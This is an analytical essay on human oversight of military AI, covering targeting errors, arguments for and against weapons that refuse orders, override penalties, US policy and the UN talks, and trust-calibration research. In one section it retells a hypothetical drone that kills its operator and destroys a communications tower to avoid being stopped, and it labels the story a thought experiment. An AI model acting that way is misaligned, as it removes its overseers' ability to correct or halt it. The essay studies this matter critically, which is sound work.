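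CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. Some accounts call the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up the information. It could also have misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest or repeated a mistake in the intelligence it received. These errors call for different remedies, since a better chatbot might invent less but would still depend on what the analyst gave it. One source said the episode "almost started a war", but that is an opinion. Boarding the ship would have been a serious incident, but how China would have responded is a guess.

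### Lavender

Accounts of Lavender, a system that Israel has used in Gaza, differ on basic facts. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who said Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or another armed group. The officers said the military knew the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. They also said that early in the war they had treated its output almost as an order, and that some had spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

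If that is accurate, operators wrongly relied on the program on a large scale. The check would have been nearly useless even with more time, because confirming that a target is a man would not reveal that the program had mistaken a male police officer or aid worker for a fighter.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 article by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept, in other words the rules of engagement.

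In this alternative account, the human error still occurs, but earlier. A commander who lowers the score at which a name becomes a target will get more targets and more mistakes, however long each reviewer takes. Both accounts could be partly true, for different units or periods. There is good evidence that Lavender exists and was used to produce targets. The claims about its error rate and the 20-second reviews come from anonymous officers, and settling the dispute would require the military's own records of scores, review times and results.

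### The drone that did not attack its operator

At a London conference in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran the US Air Force's AI Test and Operations directorate, described a simulation that never took place. In his account, a drone earned points by destroying anti-aircraft missiles, and it killed its operator when the operator forbade a strike. When the designers penalized killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

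News outlets reported Hamilton's story as a test. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* reproduces his correction, in which he also said that the Air Force had never run such an experiment, even in simulation. The story is therefore not evidence that a military AI has resisted an override.

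The story is a reasonable warning about design. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, the imaginary drone earned points for destroying targets whether or not its operator wanted them destroyed, and penalizing it for one way of silencing the operator left it free to use others. Hamilton considered the outcome plausible, but the story is not evidence of how likely real systems are to behave this way.

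### Which cases become public

Real cases can also mislead, because some outcomes are much more likely than others to become public. A wrongful strike leaves bodies and wreckage, but a civilian spared because an operator correctly cancelled a strike may never know about the danger. An operator who correctly accepts a recommendation has nothing unusual to report.

The table shows how misleading this can be. It uses the same operator as before, who cancels 80 percent of the machine's wrong strikes and 10 percent of its right ones. The machine is right 90 percent of the time. The chances of a public report are invented.

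| Outcome in 1,000 strike recommendations | Number | Chance of a public report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts a correct recommendation | 810 | 0% | 0 |
| Operator cancels a correct strike | 90 | 1% | 0.9 |
| Operator cancels a wrong strike | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Operator accepts a wrong recommendation | 20 | 50% | 10 |

Two thirds of the reports would describe wrong reliance, although it made up only 2 percent of the decisions. Someone who read only the reports would see that the operator caught four of 14 machine errors and would put the operator's success rate at 29 percent, when the true rate is 80 percent.

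Wrong reliance on these systems is also probably more undercounted when it harms strangers than when it harms allies. The Patriot shootdowns are well documented because an air force notices when one of its own aircraft fails to return, and an ally demands an inquiry. When a man is killed because a targeting program wrongly listed him as a fighter, his death may be recorded as a success.

Governments also control what becomes known. Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s, and the incident with the Chinese ship became public only because people talked to CNN months later. After Minab, the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week. According to Cohen, by early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. But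 Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings from interviews with those involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid mistakes.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the decision. The airliner's climb and the alert on the Minab record stand out because investigators know where to look. To judge whether a careful commander should have acted on the alert, they would need to know how many other targets struck that day had the same warning, and how many of those were still military.

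## Legal and ethical arguments about refusal, override and blame

After a wrongful strike, an inquiry may ask why a commander ignored a machine's warning, or why an operator let the machine go ahead. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether people should have that choice, and about who should answer for it if it turns out badly. Better data could settle some of these disagreements, such as whether machines attack civilians less often than soldiers do, but others would remain even if the machines never made a mistake.

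### The case for machines that refuse

Soldiers must obey orders, but they also have a duty to disobey some. The limits vary by country. Grimal and Pollard, two specialists in international law, write in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) that a US soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and be of use to the service. They want future robots with advanced AI to refuse some orders too.

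1. The law of war requires commanders to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians when they attack.
2. Commanders make mistakes, and some give orders out of revenge or to save themselves.
3. Future machines will be able to recognize many such orders before anyone carries them out.
4. Where such a machine is available, using it is a feasible precaution.
5. Commanders will therefore have to use these machines and respect their refusals.

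The robot that Grimal and Pollard describe would keep checking the target and weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. It would have several independent subsystems, each handling one question, and it could refuse even a lawful order if it detected that human error lay behind the order. Grimal and Pollard compare this refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which lowers the nose when the pilot has raised it too far. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX fleet in 2019. In each of the two crashes before the grounding, the pilots could not overcome the software, which relied on a single faulty sensor.

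The last step is the weakest, because a duty to use the machine does not establish a duty to obey it. A commander can take a precaution by getting the machine's warning and checking it. An objection alone gives the commander the same information as a refusal, so a refusal protects more people than an objection only when the commander hears a sound objection and insists anyway. A refusal does harm when the machine is wrong and the commander has good reason to insist.

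The balance between these effects depends on how narrow the grounds for refusal are. Suppose that one order in 1,000 is manifestly unlawful and that the machine refuses 90 percent of those. If it also refuses 1 percent of lawful orders, then 10,000 orders will produce about nine correct refusals and 100 mistaken ones. If it refuses only 0.01 percent of lawful orders, the number of mistaken refusals falls to about one. That lower error rate might be achievable if the machine refuses only orders to shoot prisoners. It seems much less likely if the machine also refuses orders motivated by revenge, since it would have to guess the commander's motive.

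Refusal is most useful against commanders who intend to break the law. An objection that the target is a school will not stop a commander who already knows that and wants to hit it. Today such a commander needs soldiers to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse. Replacing those soldiers with obedient weapons removes this check. A machine that refuses a short list of flagrant crimes might restore part of it. The commander could have someone alter the software, but that would take time and at least one more willing person.

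Some lawyers object that machines lack the agency and nuanced reasoning needed to disobey an unlawful order. Grimal and Pollard answer by assuming that future robots will make decisions well enough for people to consider them, at first sight, "conscious". Their argument doesn't need such a bold assumption, because a machine could block an unlawful attack without understanding the law, just as a fuse cuts off a dangerous current without understanding electricity.

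### Compliance without choice

Even if a machine blocks every unlawful order, there may still be something wrong with the people giving those orders. Arthur Holland Michel notes in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* (2026) that many people have endorsed machine refusal, sometimes without realizing it. Amnesty International, for example, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that a weapon able to refuse would be less objectionable.

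Holland Michel's own argument is that complying with a law means deliberately following it when one could break it. A machine that blocks an unlawful order takes this choice away from the officer who gave the order, so the officer has neither complied with the law nor broken it, but done "some third thing" that has no name yet. Widely accepted standards for using autonomous weapons lawfully require that users be able to comply with the law. Holland Michel concludes that refusal makes those standards harder to meet, and that the problem gets worse the more explicitly designers build refusal around legal rules.

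One reply is that the law of war exists largely to protect people from the officer, whatever the officer's state of mind. If the drone refuses to fire on the tractor, the farmer survives, which would matter more to the farmer than whether the officer had full legal agency. Holland Michel accepts that the practical results might be identical. His argument is about the user, so it is a reason to worry about officers who rely on such machines, but not a sufficient reason to build machines that fire when they should refuse.

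The argument also seems too broad if it covers officers whose orders are lawful. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a device that would force a man to act in a certain way if he showed signs of deciding otherwise. The man decides on his own to act that way, so the device is never used. Frankfurt argued that the man is fully responsible, even though he could not have done anything else. Similarly, an officer who spares a village out of respect for the law has complied with it, even if the drone would have refused to attack.

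A more practical danger is that officers will stop checking whether their orders are lawful because they expect the machine to block any that are not. Suppose careful officers without the machine give 10 unlawful orders in 1,000, and officers who rely on it give 50. If the machine blocks 90 percent of unlawful orders, 5 get through, half as many as without it. If it blocks 70 percent, 15 get through, which is more than without it.

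An objection from the machine avoids much of the problem Holland Michel raises, because an officer who reads it and withdraws the order has made a choice. A refusal that a second person can lift, as in Arkin's design, also leaves the choice with people. If the machine's refusal is final, the army could still investigate the officer who gave the order, because an officer who knowingly orders a massacre is dangerous even if nobody dies.

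### The freedom to hold back

Both arguments assume that a machine should stop unlawful attacks. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, focus on lawful ones. They object to autonomous weapons even while accepting, for the sake of argument, that the weapons may become more precise than people and better at following the law.

1. The law of war permits soldiers to use force against legitimate targets but doesn't oblige them to.
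2. The freedom to refrain from using that permission is fundamental to human dignity and keeps some humanity in war.
3. Autonomous weapons systematically use force to the full extent the law allows.
4. Armies should therefore not use these weapons without meaningful human control, even if the weapons obey the law perfectly.

A critic could reply that designers can program restraint. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, and a commander can put them into the machine. Arkin's ethical governor blocks even a lawful attack unless the mission requires it. In the critic's view, people could still choose to hold back, but they would make that choice before the mission.

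However, programmers can write rules for particular situations but can't anticipate everything that moves a person to mercy. In his memoir of the First World War, the British officer Robert Graves described seeing, through his telescopic sight, a German soldier taking a bath. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man.

Graves then handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. Whoever holds the rifle is free to hold back, so one soldier's restraint doesn't guarantee that the enemy survives. Some soldiers also use this freedom unfairly, by sparing people who look like themselves. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument therefore depends on the freedom being valuable in itself as well as for the lives it saves. Readers who value it only for saving lives would need to know how many it saves to judge the argument.

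The argument supports negative overrides much more than positive ones. An operator who can cancel a strike is still free to hold back, if there is time to look at the target first. The power to force a strike that the machine has declined adds nothing to that freedom. The argument is also weak for an interceptor aimed at an unmanned missile, because there is nobody in the missile to spare.

Turning this moral argument into law would be difficult. Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for meaningful human control in the general principles of the law of war and more in human rights law. In wartime the law of war usually takes priority, because courts favor the body of law that is more specific to the situation. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that human rights law might be more specific for concerns that nobody anticipated when states wrote down the laws of war. Governments that want autonomous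 weapons have an obvious reason to reject that reading.

### Comparing machines with real soldiers

The strongest case against requiring a human decision is that armies should use whichever breaks the law less often, soldiers or machines. The law of war exists to limit suffering, and soldiers who are tired, frightened or angry sometimes kill people they should have spared. If a machine would kill fewer civilians in the same situations, insisting on a human decision means accepting extra deaths. Shany and Shereshevsky cite a 2022 article by Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller that compares autonomous weapons with human soldiers and suggests that the debate tends to downplay human limitations. The crew of the USS Vincennes showed such limitations when they misread correct data under stress.

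Existing law may not rule out this view. *Reentering the Loop*, a Lieber Institute post by law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and law student Carolyn Sharp, describes a disagreement over whether the law of war requires human input into decisions to kill. Some states and the International Committee of the Red Cross hold that it does. Others argue that the law requires competent and reasonable analysis but does not require a person to perform it.

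Suppose soldiers get 1,000 lawful chances to kill an enemy fighter. They hold back 30 times, killing 970 fighters, and unlawfully kill 40 civilians. Given the same chances, a machine kills all 1,000 fighters and 10 civilians. Either way, 1,010 people die. Most people probably think civilians have a stronger claim to protection than fighters, so they will prefer the machine. Shany and Shereshevsky could still object that nobody decided whether any of the 1,000 fighters killed by the machine should live.

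Even if a machine kills fewer civilians per strike than soldiers do in tests that resemble the battlefield, it may not reduce total civilian deaths, because it may strike more often. If soldiers make 100 strikes and kill 10 civilians, a machine that kills half as many per strike but makes 300 strikes will kill 15. All 300 strikes might be lawful, because the law allows some incidental harm to civilians. A supporter of the machines could reply that more strikes might end the war sooner, though that is hard to predict.

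These positions lead to different rules for overrides. If only results matter, an army should remove an operator whose overrides do more harm than good, and the earlier decision model suggests that this could happen with a very accurate machine. If the freedom to hold back matters in itself, the army should keep the operator and accept some extra harm. Better accuracy figures would show how much extra harm that involves, but they would not settle the disagreement.

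### Penalties for unjustified overrides

Jensen and Sharp expect states to field fully autonomous weapons and assume these weapons will comply with the law. They still want commanders to have a way to "reenter" the loop, because unusual situations may exceed what the software can analyze, and because commanders cannot fairly be held responsible for a weapon they are unable to at least switch off. They expect people to hesitate more before overriding a machine as it becomes more accurate, so they want states to encourage overrides when circumstances call for them.

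They also want states to penalize officers who stop the machine from performing properly, or who make it do something unlawful or more harmful. Officers would be exempt if their intervention was justifiable in the circumstances, whatever the result. This exemption is sensible, because without it officers would be blamed for bad luck.

Even so, the penalty could deter some of the overrides that Jensen and Sharp want. The override rule compares the odds of a machine error, p / (1 − p), with M / W, the cost of a missed engagement divided by that of a wrongful strike. An officer who also fears punishment will use a different rule:

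p / (1 − p) > (M + K) / (W + L)

K is the penalty the officer expects for cancelling a correct strike, and L is the penalty for letting a wrong one go ahead. Both account for the chance that the officer escapes punishment. The table shows the effect when a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed engagement, with penalties measured in missed engagements.

| Expected penalty for a wrong cancellation (K) | Expected penalty for allowing a wrongful strike (L) | Officer cancels only if the chance of error exceeds |
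|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 9 | 34% |
| 9 | 90 | 9% |

In the second row, an officer who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the vehicle is a tractor lets the strike go ahead. Punishing both kinds of mistake equally, as in the third row, only partly corrects this. The penalties avoid distorting the officer's judgment only when they have the same ten-to-one ratio as the harms.

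In theory, the exemption for justifiable overrides keeps K at zero for any officer who acts reasonably. But officers have to predict how a board will judge their decision afterwards, when it knows the machine was right and has probably been told that the machine is right 99 percent of the time. If an officer considers the penalty as bad as 45 missed engagements and sees a one-in-five chance that the board will misjudge a reasonable override, K is 9 again.

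Command responsibility might partly offset this imbalance, since commanders can be criminally liable for violations by forces under their control. But a good-faith attack on a misidentified vehicle is often not a crime, so an officer who acts on a mistaken identification by a usually accurate system may face no penalty.

A penalty that discouraged weakly supported cancellations would sometimes be useful. In the earlier example, a vigilant operator who cancelled 10 percent of correct strikes more than doubled the harm done by a 99 percent accurate machine. Jensen and Sharp, however, want to protect overrides in rare cases that the software can't interpret correctly. The machine may report high confidence in those cases, and an officer who has little more than a sense that something is wrong has the most to fear from a review board.

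Jensen and Sharp's example is Stanislav Petrov's override of the Soviet missile warning. By his own account, his superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm. An exemption for justifiable overrides would not have protected him from that reprimand. One case is weak evidence about deterrence, and Jensen and Sharp offer no evidence of how officers respond to such penalties.

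The proposed penalty may also conflict with the freedom to hold back. If Graves had supervised a drone and cancelled its lawful strike on the bathing soldier, he would have stopped the machine from performing properly. Jensen and Sharp do not discuss whether mercy would count as a justification. If it would not, officers could be punished for using the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect.

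### Orders based on machine advice

Most people who use military AI are not commanders, and many will act on orders that someone else based on a machine's output. A soldier who commits a crime cannot simply plead that a superior ordered it. *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* (Walker-Munro, 2023) uses the example of Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, which gives soldiers a defense if the order was lawful, or if they did not know it was unlawful and "could not reasonably be expected to have known".

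Soldiers may presume that an order is lawful if it shows no clear sign of illegality and the officer who gave it was acting within their professional competence. They must ask for clarification when an order is ambiguous. Walker-Munro argues that AI will give this duty a new form without significantly changing it. Whether an order is lawful often depends on facts, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, and those facts may now come from a machine. Soldiers and commanders therefore need a way to verify what it reports, for example with aircraft, satellites or people on the ground. He adds that past reliability does not guarantee future performance.

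Suppose an officer orders a drone operator to strike a vehicle under some trees. The operator will struggle to claim that he could not have known it was a tractor if a scout had radioed to say so, but the claim is much stronger if he had only a confidence score and the box the software drew around the vehicle. The law therefore has the awkward effect of giving operators a better defense when the army gives them less independent information. A prosecutor would have to look instead at the people who designed the procedure or chose to use it.

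A machine's objection could weaken the defense. An operator who has just read that the vehicle has no turret can hardly say that nothing raised a doubt. But in the earlier model only about half of the machine's objections were correct, so an objection is better treated as a reason to check the order than as proof that it is unlawful. An operator with four seconds to act could not reasonably check much. Australian practice partly allows for this, since the duty to question an order depends on the person's rank and experience and on whether there is an emergency.

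A recommendation from software is not an order, so an operator who follows it cannot plead obedience to a superior. But if a commander has told the unit to accept the software's identifications unless someone can prove them wrong, an operator who accepts one is obeying an order, and the commander is largely responsible for the policy.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

US policy addresses few of these arguments directly. The main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase its glossary doesn't define. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and a commander could satisfy it by deciding carefully when and where to activate a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

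The directive relies heavily on review before a weapon reaches the field. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. They have to verify, among other things, that trained operators can readily understand the interface. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

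The directive contains no general duty for a weapon to refuse an unlawful order. It requires a weapon to stop or ask when it cannot keep within its limits, but this rule protects the commander's intentions, whether or not they are lawful. The people who authorize or operate the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive also states that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so a weapon that refuses too often would not meet the directive's aims. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets may not be subject to the review unless it is part of a weapon system.

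On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". This appears to leave little room for machines that refuse orders on ethical grounds, but the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". A lawyer could therefore argue that a machine that refuses a clearly unlawful order is not defying the chain of command.

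The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It bars any company from being able to disable a system that US forces depend on, or to prevent its use. A model that declines military requests because of its civilian safety training might violate that rule, although the text doesn't mention refusals. Commanders remain accountable for the legal use of AI, but the memorandum doesn't specify how to judge an officer who wrongly overrides a system.

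The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. By early December, there were no public reports that the Pentagon had issued the revised directive, though it may have done so without an announcement. NDTV reported that the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine, which is unclassified but not public, predicts that US forces may need completely autonomous systems and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't provide any.

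Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the deadline in a letter to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He warned that a rushed revision could weaken testing or reduce commanders' ability to use their judgment, and so lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to turn an ally against hosting US forces. He asked Hegseth to explain by 26 June, among other things, how the new directive would prevent decision-support systems from making mistaken recommendations.

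The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the rules more specific in its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spells out some of what that phrase requires. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control. The system must give them adequate data and keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

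Such records would help investigators judge whether an override was reasonable when the officer made it, which could make a penalty for unjustified overrides fairer. The records would be less useful if nobody had time to examine them. The bill would put a testing office in charge of checking the weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Grimal and Pollard test their proposal on the extreme case of nuclear launch, where a machine could refuse an order to fire. The ban as Liang describes it covers a decision to start a launch, so it might not prevent a machine from blocking one. A government that depends on nuclear deterrence would still have reason to reject such a machine, because an enemy who could trigger a refusal could disarm that government.

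The House committee's version is less specific and gives the Pentagon more freedom. It requires an update of the directive that takes many of the same issues into account. Liang, writing in the summer of 2026, thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), but states disagree about whether to add a protocol with specific bans and limits. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

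At the Geneva conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure.

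The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and may recommend making it a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

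A ban on weapons that target people would address much of Shany and Shereshevsky's concern, because mercy matters mainly when the target is a person. It would still allow interceptors, and it would do less about decision-support software, where human control can be nominal.

Supporters of a treaty could also pursue one through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote rather than consensus. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in one of its committees that called for negotiations. States negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons under an Assembly mandate, but no nuclear-armed state joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way might also lack the countries that build most of them. If the talks stay within the convention, one objection could stop a text that nearly every state accepts in 2028 from becoming a binding protocol.

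## Methods for matching trust to capability

Whatever rules states agree on, an operator who can override a weapon still has to judge when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers have tested several ways to improve that judgment, but few tests involved military personnel, and many measured what people said about a system rather than what they did with it.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure calibration by comparing an operator's trust or reliance with the system's accuracy in each condition where that accuracy differs. The table shows this comparison for an imaginary targeting system that is 98 percent accurate in clear terrain and 70 percent accurate in clutter, such as woods or a town. The operator follows it 95 percent of the time in both.

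| | Clear terrain | Clutter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| System is right | 98% | 70% | 95.2% |
| Operator follows it | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Reliance minus accuracy | −3 points | +25 points | −0.2 points |
| Wrong recommendations | 18 | 30 | 48 |

Overall, the operator's reliance matches the system's accuracy almost perfectly, but the operator follows the system far too often in clutter, where 30 of the system's 48 errors occur. A single question about how much the operator trusts the system would not reveal this problem either.

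Making the two percentages match within each column would not solve the problem either. An operator who followed the system 70 percent of the time in clutter, choosing at random, would cancel 21 correct strikes and only nine of the 30 wrong ones. Under the override rule, if a wrongful strike does five times as much harm as a missed target, the operator should cancel whenever the chance of error exceeds about 17 percent. An operator with no other evidence should therefore follow every recommendation in clear terrain and none in clutter.

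Researchers can measure reliance by recording people's own answers before they see the AI's advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person adopted, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejected. This avoids the apparent problem in the West Point counts, where keeping an answer that the algorithm had confirmed could be counted as algorithm aversion.

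Trust questionnaires can miss differences that ratings of single cases reveal. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, participants filled in a 30-item trust questionnaire and also rated their trust in each of 15 predictions. The case ratings differed between groups given different introductions to the AI, but the questionnaire scores did not once the researchers had adjusted for prior knowledge and how trusting people were to begin with.

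Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between a person's trust and benchmarks such as the AI's accuracy on the cases that person saw. Each person saw one of five sets of cases. For the case ratings, the set a person saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in this gap, but only about 6 percent of the variation in the ratings themselves. The researchers infer that people noticed differences in quality between the sets. However, the AI's accuracy differed between sets, so the gap would have varied even if everyone had given the same rating.

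### Telling operators where a system fails

The simplest method is to give operators the test results for each condition. Suppose the operator in the table knows only that the system is about 95 percent accurate. The chance of error seems to be under 17 percent everywhere, so the operator allows every strike. If a wrongful strike counts as five units of harm and a missed target as one, the 48 wrongful strikes do 240 units of harm. An operator who knows the accuracy in each condition cancels every strike in clutter, which leaves 18 wrongful strikes and 70 missed targets, or 160 units of harm.

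This works only if the operator can recognize clutter and the system has been tested in it. A general assurance that the system was tested is less useful, and the West Point cadets gave weight to such an assurance even though it was uninformative.

Ventura and colleagues tested disclosure by introducing an AI to five groups in different ways. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction. The calibration of this group's trust ratings differed from that of a group shown no examples on only three of the six benchmarks. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no clear difference. The researchers consider their hypothesis, that exposing limitations calibrates trust best, partly confirmed. Participants rated the predictions but did not have to act on them.

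### Showing confidence in each case

Unlike a warning given in training, a confidence score can show operators which individual recommendations are doubtful. This works only if the score is calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the recommendations marked "80 percent" are right.

Experiments have had mixed results on how much confidence scores help. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) cites a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which people's trust was better calibrated when the system's confidence was updated as it worked than when they were told only its overall reliability. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores improved calibration but not performance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarizes another study, in which confidence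 scores hardly affected trust, and the accuracy people had been told about or had observed affected it more.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a 2022 study in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than was justified. The exaggeration may have offset people's reluctance to follow good advice. In a weapon, this would be dangerous because an inflated confidence score could remove a warning when the operator needs it.

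Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested whether 65 military personnel and 64 civilians would trust a drone more if it stated how certain it was. Participants watched videos of two house searches in which a drone scouted ahead. In one search the drone gave only advice, and in the other it also gave its certainty as a percentage. Halfway through each search it wrongly reported that the way was clear, and the viewer came upon a thief or a smoking bomb. Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated its certainty. On a six-point scale, the military group's average trust was 3.54 with the percentages and 3.35 without them.

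Higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated. Before the mistake, the drone said it was 70 percent certain that the floor was clear and advised moving forward. With a 30 percent chance of danger, that advice is justified only if walking into danger unprepared is less than about 2.3 times as bad as being needlessly careful. The percentage was therefore evidence that the advice was poor, yet people trusted the drone more. The participants were watching videos, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would have moved more cautiously.

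A confidence score also leaves out how likely the operator is to be right. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) points out that people may distrust an AI's low-confidence answer even when they are less likely to be right themselves. If the software is right 60 percent of the time on blurred video and the operator 55 percent, replacing the software's answers with the operator's will usually introduce more errors than it corrects. The paper proposes using estimates of both the AI's and the person's chances of being right. With a weapon, the operator can also hold fire and look again instead of choosing between the two answers.

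### Deciding before seeing the advice

Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people commit to a judgment before they saw an AI's advice reduced over-reliance and could improve joint performance, even when the advice came with an explanation. For example, an operator who has entered "tractor" before the software labels the object a tank has a disagreement to resolve, but might never have questioned the label if it had appeared first.

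Having people give their own answer before they see the system's doesn't protect them from misplaced trust if they can no longer check that answer. Participants in Holbrook's drone-strike simulation answered first and still reversed their answers in most disagreements with the robot.

Henrique and Santos reanalyzed data from 21 endoscopists who diagnosed colon lesions on video, saw an AI's diagnosis and then answered again. The scores imply that the doctors were right about 80 percent of the time alone and 85 percent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. The analysis doesn't compare them with doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, so it can't show whether answering first helped them or made them less willing to correct their mistakes.

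The method suits target lists better than interceptors, because an operator with four seconds to act has no time for two judgments. The first judgment also has to use different information. An officer in the Minab case who had classified the building from the old record that everyone else used would have confidently written "military".

### Practicing on deliberate errors

Operators of an accurate system may finish training without seeing it fail. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, someone who practices on 50 ordinary cases has only about a 40 percent chance of seeing an error, so trainers have to include errors deliberately. In earlier research, users who had encountered errors in training checked the system's advice more often afterwards. To show that they also checked it better, an experiment would have to find that they caught more errors without rejecting more good advice.

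Practice without feedback may teach very little. Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over their 15 cases, but participants apparently never learned which predictions were right. A simulator can show the correct answer after every decision, which is often impossible in a real operation.

Planted errors can also give operators a false idea of how often the system fails. Suppose 30 percent of the recommendations are wrong in training, but only 1 percent are wrong in the field. If a wrongful strike is five times as bad as missing a valid target, an operator who still expects 30 percent and has no other evidence would cancel every strike. Counting each missed target as one unit of harm, this would do 990 units of harm over 1,000 recommendations, instead of the 50 the system would have done alone. Trainers should therefore tell operators how many errors they have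 added and put them where the real system tends to fail. For example, the Army could have drilled Patriot crews on the misclassifications its own tests had found.

### Aids that signal whom to trust

The operator could also leave the comparison to another program. Henrique and Santos use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the reward for each choice which option works best in which circumstances. Theirs takes the facts of the case and the recommendations of the person and the AI, then estimates the best answer and marks each recommendation as one to trust or distrust.

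They measure a team's calibration as

T = |G − g|

where G is the total reward that perfect decisions would have earned and g is the reward the team actually earned. T is zero if every decision was the best possible. It measures performance more than trust, because a team also loses reward when neither member knew the answer.

Henrique and Santos tested three versions of the algorithm on recorded data from earlier experiments, so no operator saw or acted on its signals. They report that the algorithm increased rewards by 10 to 38 percent compared with the original teams. On the endoscopy data, the best version was right about 96 percent of the time.

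These gains may not carry over to new cases. The endoscopy data contain 8,619 diagnoses of 504 lesions, so each lesion appears about 17 times on average. In data from a speed-dating task, the AI was right exactly 70 percent of the time in each of three groups, which suggests that people within a group judged the same few profiles. An algorithm that learned the answer for a profile could reuse it for the next participant, but a drone will often encounter vehicles that are new to it.

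A third dataset concerned the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release. The best algorithm on this dataset earned the same total in all 100 runs, although the researchers shuffled the data each time, and the total was a whole multiple of 100. This would happen if the algorithm gave every defendant a risk of zero. That answer would score well because most defendants did not break the terms, but it does not show when to trust a person or an AI.

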